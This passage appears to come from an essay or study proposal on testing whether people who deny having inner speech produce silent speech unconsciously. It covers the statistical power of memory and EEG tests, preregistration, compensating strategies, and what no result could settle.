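A test must be much more precise to classify one person than to compare groups. For a marker to appear in 80 percent of people who produce silent speech and 10 percent of people who don't, the average effect must be about 2.1 times the standard error, which is the typical error in measuring one person. A cutoff 1.28 standard errors above zero excludes 90 percent of people with no real effect, and the average for people with the effect must be another 0.84 standard errors higher for 80 percent of them to pass.

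In Nedergaard and Lupyan's study, people remembered about 0.7 fewer words from the similar-sounding lists. Suppose, as a guess, that a person's score typically varies by 1.5 words from one list to the next. With *n* lists of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/*n*). The 0.7-word difference has to be at least 2.1 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.33, which requires about 42 lists of each kind. Nedergaard and Lupyan used eight, which with the same cutoff would detect the effect in only about 36 percent of the people who have it. Forty-two lists of each kind, in each of three conditions, would take several hours spread over a few days.

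The EEG test is far less practical for individuals. In 2025 the average effect was about 0.27 times its typical variation across students. Even if all that variation were measurement noise that averages out, one person would need about 62 sessions to match the precision of that average. A single session that showed the expected difference would raise the probability of silent speech from 50 percent to only about 55 percent.

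The EEG test can still compare groups. If everyone in one group had the usual effect and nobody in the other had any, researchers would need about 215 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 1 in 100 people deny having inner speech, finding 215 of them would mean screening more than 21,000. Testing each person ten times could reduce the number to about 22 per group, if the variation is noise. Using 40 per group would leave some margin in case it isn't, but would take 800 sessions.

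It would make sense to run the memory tests on everyone first, and save the repeated EEG sessions for the people whose answer those tests left in doubt and a similar number from the other group.

### Registering the predictions

With so many tests, some would favor any given explanation by chance. The researchers would therefore register the table of predictions, the cutoffs and the rules for excluding data before starting. Nedergaard and Lupyan did not do this. After finding that pupils narrowed during simple silent counting, Kuwamizu and colleagues registered the prediction that the same would happen with phrases such as "one cat, two cats". It did not, and readers can know that this was a surprise only because they had registered the prediction.

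Yao plans to use Bayesian sequential testing, in which researchers check the evidence as they collect it and stop once it favors one hypothesis strongly enough. This suits research on people with a rare trait, because researchers don't have to keep testing after the answer is clear. The method can also produce evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot.

To find evidence that an effect is absent, the researchers would also have to decide how small an effect still counts. For the picture and word lists, they could follow Whitford and colleagues and set the limit at half the average effect in earlier research.

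The researchers would also state in advance what would count against each explanation. For an individual, the absence explanation would fail if the person had trouble with similar-sounding lists both in silence and while tapping, and the trouble disappeared while they repeated "la". The unnoticed silent speech explanation would fail if the person remembered words well but showed none of the markers across enough lists to detect them. If everyone in the denial group showed the markers, the study would support Lind's doubts about a complete absence. If the people who report a lot of inner speech didn't show them, the tests would not be working, and the researchers could not draw conclusions about anyone else from the results.

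### Compensating strategies

The proposed study relies on which lists people find hard rather than how much they remember, because people who have never used silent speech may have found other ways to do the same tasks, such as tapping their fingers or remembering meanings. A person who remembers meanings or makes up stories has no reason to confuse "bought" with "caught".

Stories could also hide silent speech in someone who normally uses it. To make stories less useful, the researchers could reuse the same few words in different orders, as Nedergaard and Lupyan did, and show them quickly. They would also ask people afterwards how they had remembered the lists. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest examining whether people who report little inner speech experience more of it when rehearsal helps. Longer lists would test this, because stories and pictures become harder to keep up. If similar-sounding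 words caused trouble only on the longer lists, that would suggest the person uses silent speech as a last resort, like Ines with her phone numbers.

### What no result could settle

If Koski completed the study and none of the markers appeared, the tests would still have covered only some hours and a few kinds of task. He might speak silently when he is angry or falling asleep, but never in a laboratory. The result would make it likely that he does without silent speech where most people rely on it, but would not show that he never produces any.

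If, instead, all of the markers appear and Koski still says he has no words in his mind, he is probably not like Nora. But if the markers appear in 80 percent of people with unconscious silent speech and in 80 percent of people who experience their silent speech but fail to notice it, finding them doesn't change the odds that he is like Tom rather than Priya. Adding more markers that are equally common in both groups wouldn't change the odds either.

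Retraining would not settle it either, because attending to silent words might make them conscious instead of revealing an experience that was already there. This fits the theory Gauker presents in the symposium. He holds that inner speech is a kind of imagination that represents speech, that much of it may be unconscious, and that it becomes conscious to give attention something to pick out. He argues against the common view that people experience inner speech whenever the brain prepares an utterance and then cancels it, because he finds it implausible that the brain's predictions become conscious every time. If he is right, practice at attending to words could change which ones a person experiences, and Koski's later reports could be accurate without showing that his earlier ones were wrong.

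Researchers could ask for details that only someone who had experienced the words would seem to know. For example, one person might silently call a pictured sofa "sofa" and another "couch". If the researchers used a list in which only one of these names sounds like the other names in the list, they could work out from Koski's mistakes which one he had used, then ask him to guess it. But even if he guessed correctly, the information might have reached his answer without his ever experiencing the word, as it seems to when people with blindsight point to a light they say they cannot see.
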